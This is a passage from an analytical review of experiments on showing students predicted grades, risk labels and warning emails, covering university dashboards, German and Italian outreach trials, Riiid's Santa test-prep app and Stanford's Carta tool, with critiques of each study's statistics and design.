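A positive effect means more anxiety. A student who starts at 2 ends 0.12 points less anxious than a similar student in the control group, but one who starts at 4 ends 0.28 points more anxious. The effect changes from negative to positive at a starting score of 2.6.

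| Starting score | Effect on intrinsic goal orientation | Effect on interpretation anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.10 | −0.32 |
| 2 | −0.86 | −0.12 |
| 3 | −0.62 | +0.08 |
| 4 | −0.38 | +0.28 |
| 5 | −0.14 | +0.48 |
| 6 | +0.10 | not on the scale |
| 7 | +0.34 | not on the scale |

The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that the predictive dashboard significantly reduced interpretation anxiety, and Kaliisa and colleagues repeat the claim in their review. The claim rests on the −0.52, which is the estimated effect on a student with a starting score of zero, but the scale begins at 1. For real students, the estimates show a modest reduction in anxiety among those who were already calm and an increase among those who were not. The evidence that the effect varies with the starting score is borderline (p = 0.053).

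Valle and colleagues also describe the motivation result too favourably. They call the predictions beneficial to students who began with high motivation, but the estimated gain is 0.1 points at a starting score of 6, compared with a loss of almost 0.9 points at a starting score of 2. The significance test shows that the effect differs between students with low and high starting scores, not that anyone gained. If the harm is real, it falls on the students who were least interested in the subject at the start, and discouragement is one possible explanation. Valle and colleagues also suggest that students misunderstood how the model worked. Full marks in an easy module, where nearly everyone does well, hardly improve the predicted grade, while a small slip in a hard module can change it considerably.

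These patterns may be due to chance. The researchers tested 14 outcomes: six kinds of motivation, six of anxiety, quiz scores and exam scores. For each questionnaire outcome they estimated four effects, an overall effect and a dependence on the starting score for each of the two dashboards. They estimated two effects each for quizzes and exams, making 52 in total. Their test resembles a one-sided p-value, which falls below 0.05 in one direction or the other about 10% of the time when there is no effect. About five of the 52 would therefore look significant by chance, which is the number the researchers found. The comparison is rough, because the estimates are related to one another and the researchers used cautious statistical assumptions that should reduce false alarms. Still, the motivation result needs a repeat trial before a university relies on it.

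The third outcome with significant results was students' negative attitudes to statistics. Students who began with strong negative attitudes became less negative, by about 0.75 points for a starting score of 4 out of 5. The fall was the same for both dashboards, so the prediction can't be the reason.

Another problem is that Valle and colleagues excluded students in the two dashboard groups who never opened their dashboard, but could not exclude the equivalent students from the control group. The control group therefore still included the kind of student who would have ignored a dashboard, and in the Dutch course such students mostly failed.

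This would favour the dashboards even if they had no effect, yet the differences in exam scores were not significant. The average score was 78.5 in the control group, 80.9 with predictions and 83.8 with class comparisons. Students typically opened their dashboards only three or four times in the semester, which may be too little to change how they studied.

The team then tried to improve the predictive dashboard by adding short prompts that explained why each topic was worth learning, which they tested in a second trial with 146 students. Valle recalls in *Dashboards for learners don't always motivate them* that they were fairly confident this would help. *The influence of task-value scaffolding in a predictive learning analytics dashboard* (Valle, Antonenko and colleagues, 2021) reports that the prompts instead increased students' anxiety about calculations and their negative attitudes to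 statistics, and had no effect on motivation or performance. Since the trial tested the prompts, it can't show whether the predictions themselves were good or bad for students. The team again measured many outcomes, so the harm may be partly due to chance. Even so, putting encouraging text next to a predicted grade is evidently not a safe way to make up for the grade's possible harm to motivation.

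### Predictions shown beside similar students

Students may find a predicted grade more meaningful if they can see how others with the same ambitions are doing. A team at the University of Amsterdam tried this in three trials. In the first two, students named the grade they were aiming for. The dashboard then showed their predicted final grade and their current results next to those of a few classmates with similar goals. The software was designed to choose classmates who were doing slightly better on average, because psychological research suggests that people try harder when those ahead of them seem within reach. The prediction appeared as a bell-shaped curve to show its uncertainty.

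The first paper, *Learning analytics dashboard for motivation and performance* (2020), reported higher motivation and higher final grades in a trial of 72 students. Fleur, van den Bos and Bredeweg (2023) reanalysed that trial and added a second in *Social comparison in learning analytics dashboard supporting motivation and academic achievement*. They also conclude that the dashboard raised both achievement and extrinsic motivation, the wish to do well for the sake of grades or other people's approval.

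The figures in the paper's supplement, *Social Comparison in Learning Analytics Dashboard to support motivation and academic achievement*, are less convincing. The first report found that students with the dashboard did 11% better on homework, but this was no longer significant in the new analysis, which allowed the difference between the groups to change over time. The finding therefore depends on the choice of analysis. The new result doesn't quite refute the earlier one, because adding a term for change over time alters what the main estimate measures, as with the −0.52 in the statistics course.

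In the second trial, quiz grades were the same in both groups. Students with the dashboard scored about 0.85 points higher out of 10 on computer practicals, but the 95% interval runs from 0.15 points lower to 1.86 points higher. The motivation result comes from only 26 students in the first trial. Extrinsic motivation rose by about 0.2 points in students with the dashboard and fell by about 0.9 points in those without it, so most of the difference came from the control group. Intrinsic motivation fell by a similar amount in both groups.

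For the third trial, the team built a new dashboard, IguideME, and randomly gave it to 31 of the 62 third-year students in an eight-week elective (Fleur, Marshall and colleagues, 2023, *IguideME*). It predicted each student's grade and compared the student with 10 to 12 classmates who had similar goals, no longer selecting classmates who were slightly ahead. It also displayed reading, attendance and study time, and produced messages such as "You have to put more effort into" a given activity.

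Among the 41 students who had completed the questionnaires, three of 15 measures differed significantly between groups at the end of the course. The researchers describe these differences as large, but part of each difference was already present at the start.

| Measure | Dashboard group, start to end | Control group, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and monitoring one's own learning | 4.76 to 4.98 | 4.31 to 4.50 |
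| Learning with other students | 4.12 to 4.01 | 3.61 to 3.09 |
| Wanting to do better than others | 4.55 to 4.58 | 4.04 to 3.54 |

On the first measure, the dashboard group improved by 0.22 points and the control group by 0.19, so the dashboard can hardly explain the gap. On the other two, the dashboard group's scores barely changed while the control group's declined. The dashboard may have prevented a decline, but a few unusual answers could produce the same pattern in groups of 23 and 18. Self-efficacy and intrinsic motivation, which the researchers had hoped to raise, did not differ significantly between the groups.

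The academic results were mixed as well. Students with IguideME were more likely to do the 14 reading assignments (69% compared with 54%) and did better on some of them. They also scored higher on the three exam questions that asked for analysis or evaluation, averaging 7.9 compared with 6.8. They did no better on the other 17 questions, and their final course grades did not differ from the control group's.

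### What the prediction itself contributes

Even a clear success in one of these trials would leave open which part of the dashboard had caused it.

| Trial | Prediction | Comparison with others | Other extras for the dashboard group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch programming course | Expected grade and pass forecast | Average of the year group | Progress charts, weekly email |
| American statistics course, prediction group | Probability of each letter grade | None | A separate web page |
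| First two Amsterdam trials | Final grade with its uncertainty | Slightly better classmates with similar goals | Display of current results |
| IguideME | Final grade | Classmates with similar goals | Activity data, written messages |

The trial in the programming course randomly assigned the whole package, so better quiz scores could have come from the predicted grade, the class average, or the weekly email that reminded students of the course. Hellings and Haelermans argue that the reminder had no separate effect, because the estimated effect of being offered the dashboard (0.16) is almost the same as that of opening it (0.19). This does not follow, because the second number is the first divided by the share of quiz-takers who opened the dashboard, about 85%. The two would be close whatever had caused the improvement. Other researchers have directly tested forecasts sent by email, without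 a dashboard.

The effects of a dashboard's parts can also cancel out. Suppose a predicted grade discourages students and lowers their exam results by two points, while a comparison with similar classmates raises them by two. A trial of the full dashboard would find no effect, and the university might scrap both parts when it would have done better to remove only the prediction. Fleur and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not separate the effects of the peer comparison, the grade prediction and the information about individual progress.

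The trial in the statistics course comes closest to testing the prediction alone, because its predictive dashboard did not compare students with anyone and the control group got the same reminders. But the trial's other dashboard both described past performance and compared students with their classmates, so the two dashboards differed in more than the prediction. The published tests compare each dashboard with the control group, so they don't directly show whether predicting a grade worked better or worse than describing past performance.

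A trial with four equal groups could separate the effect of the predicted grade from that of the comparison with classmates. One group would see no dashboard, one only the predicted grade, one only the comparison, and one both. All four would get the same reminders. The average effect of the prediction would be the difference between the two groups that saw it and the two that did not, since the comparison would be equally common in both pairs. The researchers should also ask students to forecast their own grades before and after seeing the display. The published results of these trials cover marks, study activity, motivation and anxiety, but not whether predictions made students' own estimates more accurate, which is the main reason for showing them.

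Such a trial would need many more students than the existing ones. To have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, a trial needs roughly 16/*d*² students in each half. For an effect of 0.1, that is 1,600 in each half, or 3,200 altogether. Testing whether a prediction has a different effect when classmates' results appear beside it takes about four times as many students, 12,800, if the difference to be detected is also 0.1. No single course in the Dutch or American trials had close to 3,200 students, but the online course in Türkiye had more than 25,600.

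## Trials of forecasts and risk warnings sent to students

Many students in the Dutch programming course stopped checking their dashboard after the first few weeks. With messages, students don't have to remember to visit a page. A message can also contain only a prediction, so a trial of messages can test the prediction without class averages and progress charts.

### A forecast sent three times

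Hasan and Khan (2023), in *An AI-based intervention for improving undergraduate STEM learning*, tested a very simple message. In autumn 2019 they told all 65 students in a first course on discrete structures, the mathematics behind computing, at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln that "an AI" would send them three forecasts. At the end of weeks 6, 9 and 12, a randomly chosen 32 students received a risk label that a model had derived from their marks so far. "Good" meant a predicted grade of at least 90%, "Fair" 80% to 89%, "Prone-to-Risk" 70% to 79%, and "At-Risk" anything lower. The other 33 received a message that the AI was "Unable to make a prediction".

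Three of the 32 students with forecasts failed the course (9%), compared with nine of the other 33 (27%). The 18-point difference is very large for three short messages, but its 95% interval runs from about zero to 36 points.

Hasan and Khan report a p-value of 0.035 from a one-sided test, which checked only whether forecasts prevent failure. A two-sided test would have been more appropriate, because a low forecast might also discourage students, and it would give a p-value of roughly 0.07. Even on the one-sided test, one more failure among the students with forecasts would have raised the p-value above the usual 0.05 threshold.

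In a trial this small, the difference in failure rates had to reach about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant. If forecasts prevent, say, five failures per hundred students, a significant result would have overstated the effect about threefold. Detecting a rise in the pass rate from 73% to 78% takes at least 570 students in each group, according to the formula in Gower-Winter and Krempl's paper.

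The two groups also differed before the first forecast went out. The evidence comes from an earlier manuscript on the same trial of 65 students, Hasan and Khan's *Variability in the Effectiveness of Psychological Interventions based on Machine Learning* (2020), which reports the percentage of students who moved between score bands from week 6 to the end of the course. Those percentages imply the following numbers.

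| Score at week 6 | With forecasts: students | of whom failed | Without forecasts: students | of whom failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 64 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 64 to 78 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 79 to 88 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 89 or more | 12 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 3 | 33 | 9 |

By chance, nine students in the control group already had failing scores before the forecasts, compared with five in the forecast group. Hasan and Khan found no statistically significant difference between the groups at that point, but in groups this small, a difference can affect the results without being significant. If the control group had started with the forecast group's mix of scores, and students in each score band had failed at the same rates as before, about 16% of the control group would have failed instead of 27%. The gap between the groups would then have been about 6 points. Adjusting the forecast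 group to the control group's mix instead gives a gap of about 11 points. Under either adjustment, a good part of the apparent effect came from the difference in starting scores.

It is unclear how many students saw the forecasts. Of the 24 students with forecasts who answered a survey, ten said they had never used the app that displayed them. If those ten were typical and saw no forecast, the other 58% of students must account for the whole 18-point difference, and their failure rate would have to fall by 31 points. That is more than the control group's entire failure rate of 27%. The difference is more plausible if some students read the forecast in the notification email, which contained it according to the 2023 paper. Hasan and Khan also report that 12 of the 14 active users put in more effort after seeing the predictions, but six of those 12 had answered "Not always".

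The control message also complicates the comparison. A student told three times that the AI can't make a prediction may worry about what is wrong with their record, or may stop taking the system seriously. Hasan and Khan acknowledge that they don't know how the message affected people. The trial compares two messages, so it can't show how either compares with sending no message.

### Why students might respond differently

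The 2020 manuscript examines why a forecast helps some students and not others. It concludes that forecasts made the most difference to students who scored between 64 and 78 at week 6, but this is based on only 11 students. Three of the seven in the control group slipped from a pass to a fail, and none of the four with forecasts did. Students just above the pass mark are a plausible group to benefit, because a little more work can decide their result.

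Hasan and Khan also conclude that students at the same level reacted differently to the same forecast, because students who started in one band finished in several. This doesn't follow, because students in the control group, who received no forecasts, also finished in different bands. In the 64-to-78 band, the control group's results were more scattered than those of students who received forecasts. A student's reaction is the difference between their result with the forecast and the result they would have had without it, and only one of these can be observed. Hasan and Khan suspect that social and psychological background explains the variation, but they did not measure students' backgrounds.

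Their other suggestion, which they support with figures, is that inaccurate forecasts weakened the effect. On records from earlier years, the model put 64% of students in the right category at week 6, 73% at week 9 and 78% at week 12. Some labels were much less reliable than others. The label was correct for only 44% of the students called "Prone-to-Risk" at week 6, but for 88% of those called "At-Risk" at week 12. The app didn't show students how reliable each label was, so they couldn't tell which to take more seriously. The wording of the lowest label was also misleading, because it covered every predicted grade below 70%, including passing grades above 64%.

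### Warning emails in Germany

A much larger German trial tested a warning about dropping out of the degree, rather than a forecast for one course. According to its registry entry, *FragSte* (Berens, 2025), the trial ran from March 2018 to June 2019 with a planned 1,600 observations. A model used students' results from their first semesters to identify those at risk, in one wave during the second semester and another during the third. The researchers then randomly chose which at-risk students would receive an email warning them and telling them that the university offered various kinds of support. Some students who remained at risk received a second email.

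*Keeping an Eye on Students* (Berens, Henao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the warning emails had no significant effect on average. Students who had been active before the warning registered for up to two fewer exam courses and got modestly better grades, particularly outside science and engineering. Inactive students did not respond. In structured programmes, presumably those that fix the order of courses, students became slightly more likely to drop out.

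*FragSte 2.0*, the final report of the follow-up project, explains that some people in Germany enrol for a cheap travel pass, child benefit or a residence permit and never mean to graduate. Two older studies it cites put the share of these inactive students at about 30%, one of them for physics degrees. A model can easily predict that they will drop out, but a warning gives them no reason to change their plans. They also lower the average effect of a warning. If 30% of the recipients can't respond and the others each pass one more exam, the average gain is only 0.7 exams.

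The findings about active students are much less certain than the overall result. *FragSte 2.0* describes the same experiment and also finds no meaningful overall change, but it reports nearly the opposite pattern for subgroups. Active students in computing, mathematics and science responded to a warning at the end of the second semester by registering for more exams and passing more credits. Students in business and engineering did not significantly change their behaviour, though there was some sign that they were more likely to drop out. Both accounts could be true if the first describes other subjects or another wave. However, the team registered the trial only in March 2025, almost six years after it ended, and the registration lists no subgroups planned in advance. With two waves, several subjects and two levels of activity, a few striking differences would probably appear by chance.

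In a smaller German study, *Effects of Early Warning Emails on Student Performance*, Klenke, Massing and colleagues (2023) predicted each student's probability of passing an introductory statistics course and sent a warning email to those below a cut-off. They compared students just below the cut-off with students just above it, rather than assigning the emails at random. If the cut-off were 40%, a student at 39% would get the email and a student at 41% would not. These students are nearly alike, so a sudden jump in exam results at the cut-off would be the email's effect. The estimated effect was positive but too imprecise to rule out zero, and the researchers describe a single email as only a weak signal. Even a clear result would apply only to students near the cut-off, not to those with the worst prospects.

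### Is a lighter load a benefit or a retreat?

Even if the warnings did lead active students to take fewer exams and get better grades, as Berens and colleagues report, better average grades don't establish the success implied by their term "strategic workload adjustment". Suppose a student has registered for five exams with a pass mark of 50, and would score 80, 70, 60, 45 and 40. The average is 59. If the student withdraws from the last two, the average rises to 70, although the student has learned nothing more and still passes three exams.

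Withdrawing could still be sensible. It spares the student two failures, which matters at a university that limits resits. The student might also use the free time to study for the exam on which they would have scored 45, and then withdraw from only one exam and pass four. But a student who loses confidence might also withdraw from the exam on which they would have scored 60, and then pass only two. The average grade rises again, to 75, so a higher average doesn't show whether withdrawing helped the student. Credits passed in the following semesters would be a better measure, and graduation would be better still.

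The warning's timing could also harm students. In a programme where second-year courses require the first-year ones, putting off two exams may delay a student by a year. This might be why dropout rose slightly in structured programmes, though the warning may instead have persuaded some students there that they were unsuited to the degree.

Dropping out is not always the worse outcome. A student who would have left in the sixth semester anyway saves two years by leaving in the second. But in *FragSte 2.0*, predictions that included exam results correctly classified only about 81% of students as future graduates or dropouts, so some of those who received a warning would have graduated. If the email persuades one of them to leave, the university will record the mistaken prediction as correct.

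### Using predictions to offer help

A university can use a prediction to decide which students to contact without telling them about the prediction. In *Nudging communication for students at risk*, Agasisti, Cannistrà and Paganoni (2026) describe such a trial at the Politecnico di Milano, an Italian technical university. A model estimated first-year engineering students' probability of dropping out from their background and first-semester results. The 2,000 students with estimates between roughly 25% and 90% each received one of three emails about free tutoring, none of which mentioned a prediction.

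The control group's email only described the tutoring. A second version added that earlier studies had shown its value for "students like you who have encountered difficulties in their first exams". A third acknowledged that the degree takes effort and sacrifice, and mentioned former students' professional satisfaction.

The second version increased sign-ups by about two and a half percentage points, a result significant only at the 10% level. Based on the published estimates, sign-ups rose from roughly 5% to between 7% and 8%, or about 17 extra students out of the 687 who received that email. The third version made no difference. The researchers suggest that reminding students of distant rewards may discourage those who have just had a bad first semester.

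Agasisti and colleagues did not test whether the emails improved grades or reduced dropout. In their separate comparison from the year before, at-risk students who enrolled in tutoring gained 5.8 more credits in the semester than similar students who did not. If tutoring caused all of that difference, the better email would have added only about 0.14 credits per recipient (0.025 × 5.8). The real figure is probably lower. The researchers matched students on characteristics such as school grades and family income, which don't show how determined a student was to stay, so this comparison may have the same self-selection problem as comparisons of dashboard users with non-users.

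In a pilot, the university had emailed only students whose predicted probability of dropping out was above 90%. Students just above that line were no more likely to sign up for tutoring than students just below it, and the estimated effect was, if anything, negative. Many of these students had probably already decided to leave. An email is least likely to influence the students with the highest predicted risk, so the best people to contact may be those with a middling risk.

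For *Learning Analytics for Early Identification of At-Risk Students and Feedback Intervention*, a team based mainly at Monash University in Melbourne (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on one year's programming course and used it the next year to find students likely to score below 50%. The model ranked the new students fairly well. Given one student who would fail and one who would pass, it rated the first as the greater risk more than 80% of the time. The students it flagged received two emails during the semester about their participation in the online activities. Feedback specialists worded the emails politely and included concrete suggestions for what students could do differently, hoping to strengthen the relationship between student and teacher.

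Within two weeks, more than 30% of the at-risk students had visited an activity they had previously ignored. Students also open new activities as a course moves on and deadlines approach, so this figure doesn't show how many visits the emails caused. Those who answered a survey were generally satisfied, and 60% wanted more frequent messages. But only 9.27% of the at-risk students answered, and students who dislike an email are unlikely to fill in a survey about it.

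### Showing a prediction or acting on it

Few studies compare these approaches. Dai and colleagues surveyed the literature and found that most research on at-risk students focuses on improving the models, with much less attention to what happens when somebody uses them. Studies that test an intervention often measure only an early step, such as a click or a registration.

| Study | What students received | What the researchers measured | Result |
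|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and Khan | Own risk label, three times | Passing the course | 18 points fewer failures; groups unequal at the start |
| Klenke and colleagues | Warning email | Exam performance | Positive but imprecise |
| Berens and colleagues | Warning email | Exam registrations, grades, dropout | No significant average effect |
| Agasisti and colleagues | Invitation to tutoring | Signing up for tutoring | About 2.5 points more with one wording |
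| Dai and colleagues | Feedback on participation | Visits to neglected activities | Over 30% made one; cause unclear |

These results don't show that hiding the prediction works better. The study with the most impressive effect displayed it, but that study was tiny, and the two that only offered help or feedback did not establish any effect on marks. The reason to act on a prediction without showing it is that mistakes do less harm, and students can't over-trust a prediction they never see. A student whom the Milan model wrongly flags gets an unnecessary invitation to free tutoring, while a student who is going to pass but whom the Nebraska model wrongly flags reads "You are At-Risk" a week before an exam.

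Withholding the forecast also has drawbacks. Students who don't know their predicted result can't use it to decide whether to drop a course or how to divide their time. They may also guess why the university is contacting them. A Milan student who reads about "students like you" can tell that somebody has looked at their exam results, and may imagine a worse forecast than the real one.

To test whether a predicted result makes an offer of tutoring more persuasive or puts at-risk students off, universities could email the same offer to two randomly chosen groups of these students and include the prediction in only one group's email. Researchers could then compare both sign-ups and credits passed.

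The decision to use email may matter more than the wording of the message. *FragSte 2.0* also describes inviting students to try an online questionnaire about their motivation, which involved no prediction. Between 4% and 9% accepted the first invitations, even with small payments, compared with 44% when the researchers asked in person in class. Part of that gap arises because students who come to class are probably keener than those who don't. The students a model flags are often absent from class.

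## Experiments on a test-preparation app and on course-planning tools

Study apps and course-planning websites allow much larger experiments than a single course does, because thousands of people use them. A Korean company compared two ways of predicting scores among 67,470 users of its English app, and Stanford University ran two experiments with about 6,000 undergraduates each. All the app's users saw a predicted score, while Stanford's website showed the grades of past students, so none of these experiments compared seeing a prediction with not seeing one. Researchers in Ecuador did test personal grade predictions, but the predictions were for an imaginary student.

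### How Santa predicts a score

Santa is an app for practising the TOEIC, a test of English listening and reading with scores from 10 to 990. A new user first answers 7 to 11 diagnostic questions, and after each answer the app updates an expected TOEIC score in the corner of the screen. The user can then register, answer some free questions and pay for full access. In 2020 Riiid, which makes Santa, was replacing the model that calculates the score. *Prescribing Deep Attentive Score Prediction Attracts Improved Student Engagement* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes the old and new models and an experiment that compared them.

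The older model first estimates how likely the user is to answer each question correctly. It represents the user by a list of numbers, which stand for hidden abilities, and each question by a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products gives *X*, a measure of how well the user understands the question. The chance of a correct answer is then

*a* + (1 − *a*)/(1 + e^(−*c*(*X* − *b*))).

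Here *a* is the lowest possible chance, which allows for lucky guesses, while *b* and *c* control where and how steeply the chance rises. For example, if a hypothetical user has abilities of 1 and 2, and a question has the values 0.5 and 0.75, *X* is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.75 = 2. If *a* is 0.25, *b* is 0 and *c* is 1, the chance of a correct answer is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.88 = 0.91. The model averages these chances separately for the listening and reading questions, converts each average into a section score with a quadratic formula, and adds the two scores.

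The newer model is designed to cope with a shortage of exam results. Riiid has millions of recorded answers, but users take the TOEIC at a test centre, so the company learns their official scores only if they report them. By offering small rewards, it collected 2,594 scores in six months. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment Modeling*, therefore trained the model in two stages. First they took 93 million answers from 414,375 users, hid whether a random 60% of the answers were correct and on time, and trained a neural network to fill in the gaps from the surrounding answers. Then they replaced the network's last layer and trained the whole network to predict the official scores. A network that can predict which questions someone will get right already has much of the information needed to estimate their score. In their tests, the first stage cut the mean absolute error from 74 points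 to 58.

Lee and colleagues report an average error of 49.8 points for the new model, compared with 78.9 for the old one, based on 519 official scores from 466 users. The new model's error is about 5% of the scale, but most users who report a score get between 700 and 900, so always guessing 800 would be within 100 points for most of them. Kim, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Transfer by Discriminative Pre-training for Academic Performance Prediction*, found that a later version was far less accurate for people who scored below 200, because the training data contained very few of them.

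These error figures also come from committed users. In the later dataset, the median record before an official exam contained 736 interactions with the app, whereas a newcomer has answered at most 11 questions. Neither paper reports the error for scores based on so few answers, which are the scores newcomers see when they decide whether to keep using the app.

### Did a more accurate score make people study more?

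From 24 February to 2 April, Riiid randomly gave the older model to 50,451 users and the newer one to 17,019.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, measured separately | 78.9 | 49.8 |
| Finished the diagnostic test | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| Registered | 43.1% | 44.6% |
| Questions answered afterwards, average | 20.0 | 22.7 |
| Bought full access | 2.37% | 2.73% |
| Revenue per user | $2.83 | $3.23 |

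Lee and colleagues report no significance tests, but readers can check the difference in purchases using the reported percentages, which imply about 1,196 buyers in the first group and 465 in the second. If the models made no difference, a gap this large in purchase rates would arise less than 1% of the time. The 95% interval for the increase runs from about 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points, and the central estimate is one extra buyer for every 280 newcomers. Completed diagnostic tests and registrations also rose by more than chance would usually produce.

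The increase in questions answered is harder to judge, because the paper doesn't report how much users varied. In Riiid's later data, the mean number of interactions per user was 311 but the median was only 50, so a few heavy users can raise an average considerably. The published totals also contain a mistake, since they put registrations at 28,065 out of 67,470 users, or 41.6%, which is lower than the rate in either group.

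The new model probably changed how some users behaved, but its accuracy may not have been the reason. Lee and colleagues argue that users can compare their predicted score with their actual one, and that a closer match makes them trust the app and study more. This could happen with new users who had taken the TOEIC before, but other new users had nothing to compare the prediction with. The researchers also didn't ask any users what they believed about the prediction.

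A second explanation is that one model showed systematically higher scores than the other. A model that shows 750 to someone who would get 700 has the same absolute error as one that shows 650, but if this person needs 800, the goal looks closer with the first model. Either model could sell more lessons, depending on whether users buy more when encouraged or when alarmed. Lee and colleagues don't report the average score each group saw, which would have been the simplest way to check this.

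The models may have differed in other noticeable ways, such as how much the score jumped after each answer. According to *Creating A Neural Pedagogical Agent by Jointly Learning to Review and Assess* (2019), an earlier version of Santa chose its diagnostic questions in real time to make the predicted score as accurate as possible. If the app still did this in 2020, changing the model could also have changed the questions.

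Riiid could isolate the effect of accuracy by giving everyone the new model and adding a random error, upwards as often as downwards, to the scores of half the users. The two groups would then see the same scores on average, differing only in accuracy. However, the company would be knowingly misinforming half its users. A more acceptable first step would be to check whether the increase in study came mainly from people who already had an official score.

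Even if accuracy increased engagement, users may not have learned more. Lee and colleagues did not compare TOEIC results between the groups, and 2.7 extra questions is very little practice for a 200-question exam. Engagement and learning don't always rise together. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports better learning with no detectable change in engagement, measured by attendance, homework completion or time spent, depending on the class. That trial tested teaching tools, not predicted scores. In another 2026 study, of a tutoring app for secondary-school science, each additional question a pupil answered was associated with about 0.18 more marks on the final test. But *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) notes that keener pupils may simply answer more questions.

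### Changing the page around the score

Later in 2020, Riiid ran two more experiments on the page that new users see after the diagnostic test. *AI-Driven Interface Design for Intelligent Tutoring System Improves Student Engagement* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. Every version of the page showed an estimated score, so the experiments tested what appeared around the prediction.

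The first experiment compared a page with and without a radar chart, a five-sided figure that plots a user's profile against the average for people around their target score. Its five axes were expected exam performance, the chance of answering correctly, the chance of answering in time, the chance of continuing the current session, and "engagement", which the company described as the probability that the user would keep studying with Santa. But the company trained the engagement model on which users had paid, assuming that paying users are highly engaged. A newcomer with a low value on this axis might have thought it reflected their attitude to studying, when it showed that they did not resemble a paying customer.

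Of the 1,486 users with the chart, 93 (6.26%) paid, compared with 73 of the 1,391 users without it (5.25%). The paper reports this as a 22.68% increase, but its figures give 19%. If the chart had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

The second experiment compared this page with a longer one. The longer page did not show the target score next to the estimate, but it added a skills profile, recommended lectures, a study plan and pop-up explanations of the models. It also showed how the estimated scores of similar users had changed, including an average after 60 hours of study. That average can only include people who studied for 60 hours, so it may be too optimistic for someone still deciding whether to start. Of the 9,722 users who got the longer page, 6.22% paid, compared with 5.60% of the 9,442 who got the shorter one. This result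 is stronger than the first experiment's but still just misses the usual significance threshold (p ≈ 0.07).

If the increases are real, they weaken the argument from Riiid's first experiment, because purchases rose without any improvement in the score's accuracy. They also suggest how over-trust could arise. Kim, Suh and colleagues wanted the radar chart to make Santa look more like an AI teacher, and the explanations to give users "a feeling that the AI is actually analyzing them". Such features can make a prediction more convincing without making it more accurate. The experiments don't show that this happened, because the researchers measured purchases and free questions answered but did not ask users how much they trusted the score.

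### The commercial incentive

All the researchers behind both papers worked for Riiid, and they used revenue as a measure of student engagement. Paying does show some commitment, but Riiid profits whether or not users learn anything. Santa asks new users for money soon after telling them how far they are from their goal, so Riiid benefits most from the display that sells best, which may not be the most accurate. Nothing in either paper suggests that the company adjusted its scores to increase sales, but an outside researcher would need the displayed scores and later exam results to check.

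Companies can also advertise a rise in the prediction itself. According to a press release reposted by CIO Influence, students who use R.test, Riiid's app for American college admission tests, can "quickly improve their predicted test scores". Riiid calculates both the earlier and later scores, so a student can appear to make progress without taking the real exam. In the app-store listing for *Santa*, another of its apps, Riiid advertises an average gain of 165 points from 20 minutes of study a day.

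Predicted scores remain part of the app's marketing. Riiid now calls itself Socra AI and has licensed official material for a TOEFL version of Santa from ETS, which owns the exam, according to TOEFL Resources' *Socra partners with ETS on TOEFL app*. The company's press release, ohsem.me's *Santa AI TOEFL Redefines Test Preparation*, describes practice scores as highly reliable indicators of test-day performance but gives no error figure. It also advertises the same scoring engine as the official exam. But ETS explains in *Why Two AIs?* (2025) that its own mock tests use a faster system than the one that marks the real test. To judge a practice score, a learner would need to know which system produced it and how far such scores usually are from official ones.

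Other recent work has examined the accuracy of predictions or described new ways to display them. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Role of Intelligent Tutors in K-12 Education* describes research that used students' first two to five hours of activity in learning software to predict external test results months later. That is far more evidence than Santa has when it shows its first scores, but the research examined the quality of the predictions, not their effect on learners. *Every iota counts* (Fletcher, Bhargava and Tasneem, 2026) presents a platform for large university courses that gives each student both an optimistic and a realistic grade forecast. Showing both could make it clearer that the result isn't fixed, though some students may look only at the better one.

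### Past students' grades at Stanford

Carta, a website that Stanford launched in 2016, helps undergraduates choose courses. For each course, it shows student reviews, the weekly hours that past students reported, the share who dropped it and the distribution of past grades. The grade distribution is not a predicted score, because everyone who looks up a course sees the same one, but students may treat it as a prediction. For example, a student who sees that most people got an A may expect to get one too.

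In *How a data-driven course planning tool affects college students' GPA*, Chaturapruek, Dee and colleagues (2018) first tested Carta on 6,516 undergraduates. A random half were encouraged to use the site through a link on their official to-do list and an email from the university registrar recommending it. Of these students, 80% used Carta, compared with 52% of the others. At the end of the autumn term, the encouraged students' grade averages were 0.05 standard deviations lower than the others', after adjustment for earlier grades, year and subject (p = 0.005).

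From this difference, the researchers estimate that using Carta lowered a student's average by 0.28 standard deviations. Stanford University's *Knowing previous students' grades affects undergraduates' GPA, Stanford scholars find* gives this as 0.16 grade points, or about half the distance from a B+ to a B. The method is the same as in the Dutch dashboard trial, but dividing 0.05 by the 27-point gap in use gives a little under 0.2, not 0.28. The discrepancy may arise because the estimate counts only students who logged in before the deadline for dropping courses, while the published rates of use run until December.

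The estimate also assumes that the encouragement affected grades only by turning non-users into users. This is doubtful for first-year students, because 84% of those who got no encouragement used Carta anyway, compared with 97% of those who were encouraged. The encouraged students also started earlier and used the site on more days. If earlier or heavier use affects grades, part of the effect came from students who would have used Carta anyway, and the estimate wrongly attributes that part to the few who used it only because they were encouraged. The 0.05 figure is safer because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

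The estimated loss was 0.47 standard deviations for first- and second-years and 0.16 for older students. When first-years were excluded because they had no earlier grades, the loss was 0.35 for students with below-average records and 0.07 for the rest. These estimates suggest that newer and weaker students are more vulnerable, but neither difference is statistically significant because the estimates are so imprecise.

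Carta shows so many things that this experiment couldn't identify the cause. In autumn 2017, the team ran a second experiment with 5,989 students, in which the panels showing past grades and weekly hours each started either open or folded. Students could unfold a panel with a click, and those who had both panels folded opened 47% of the grade panels they came across. The experiment therefore compared easy access with slightly harder access, so the effects are probably smaller than if the information had been shown to some students and withheld from others.

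Unfolding the grades panel lowered students' averages by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.021), while unfolding the hours panel had no significant effect overall. A further analysis compared all four combinations of folded and unfolded panels. The figures are differences, in standard deviations, from the group with both panels folded.

| | Hours folded | Hours open |
|---|---|---|
| Grades folded | 0 | +0.06 |
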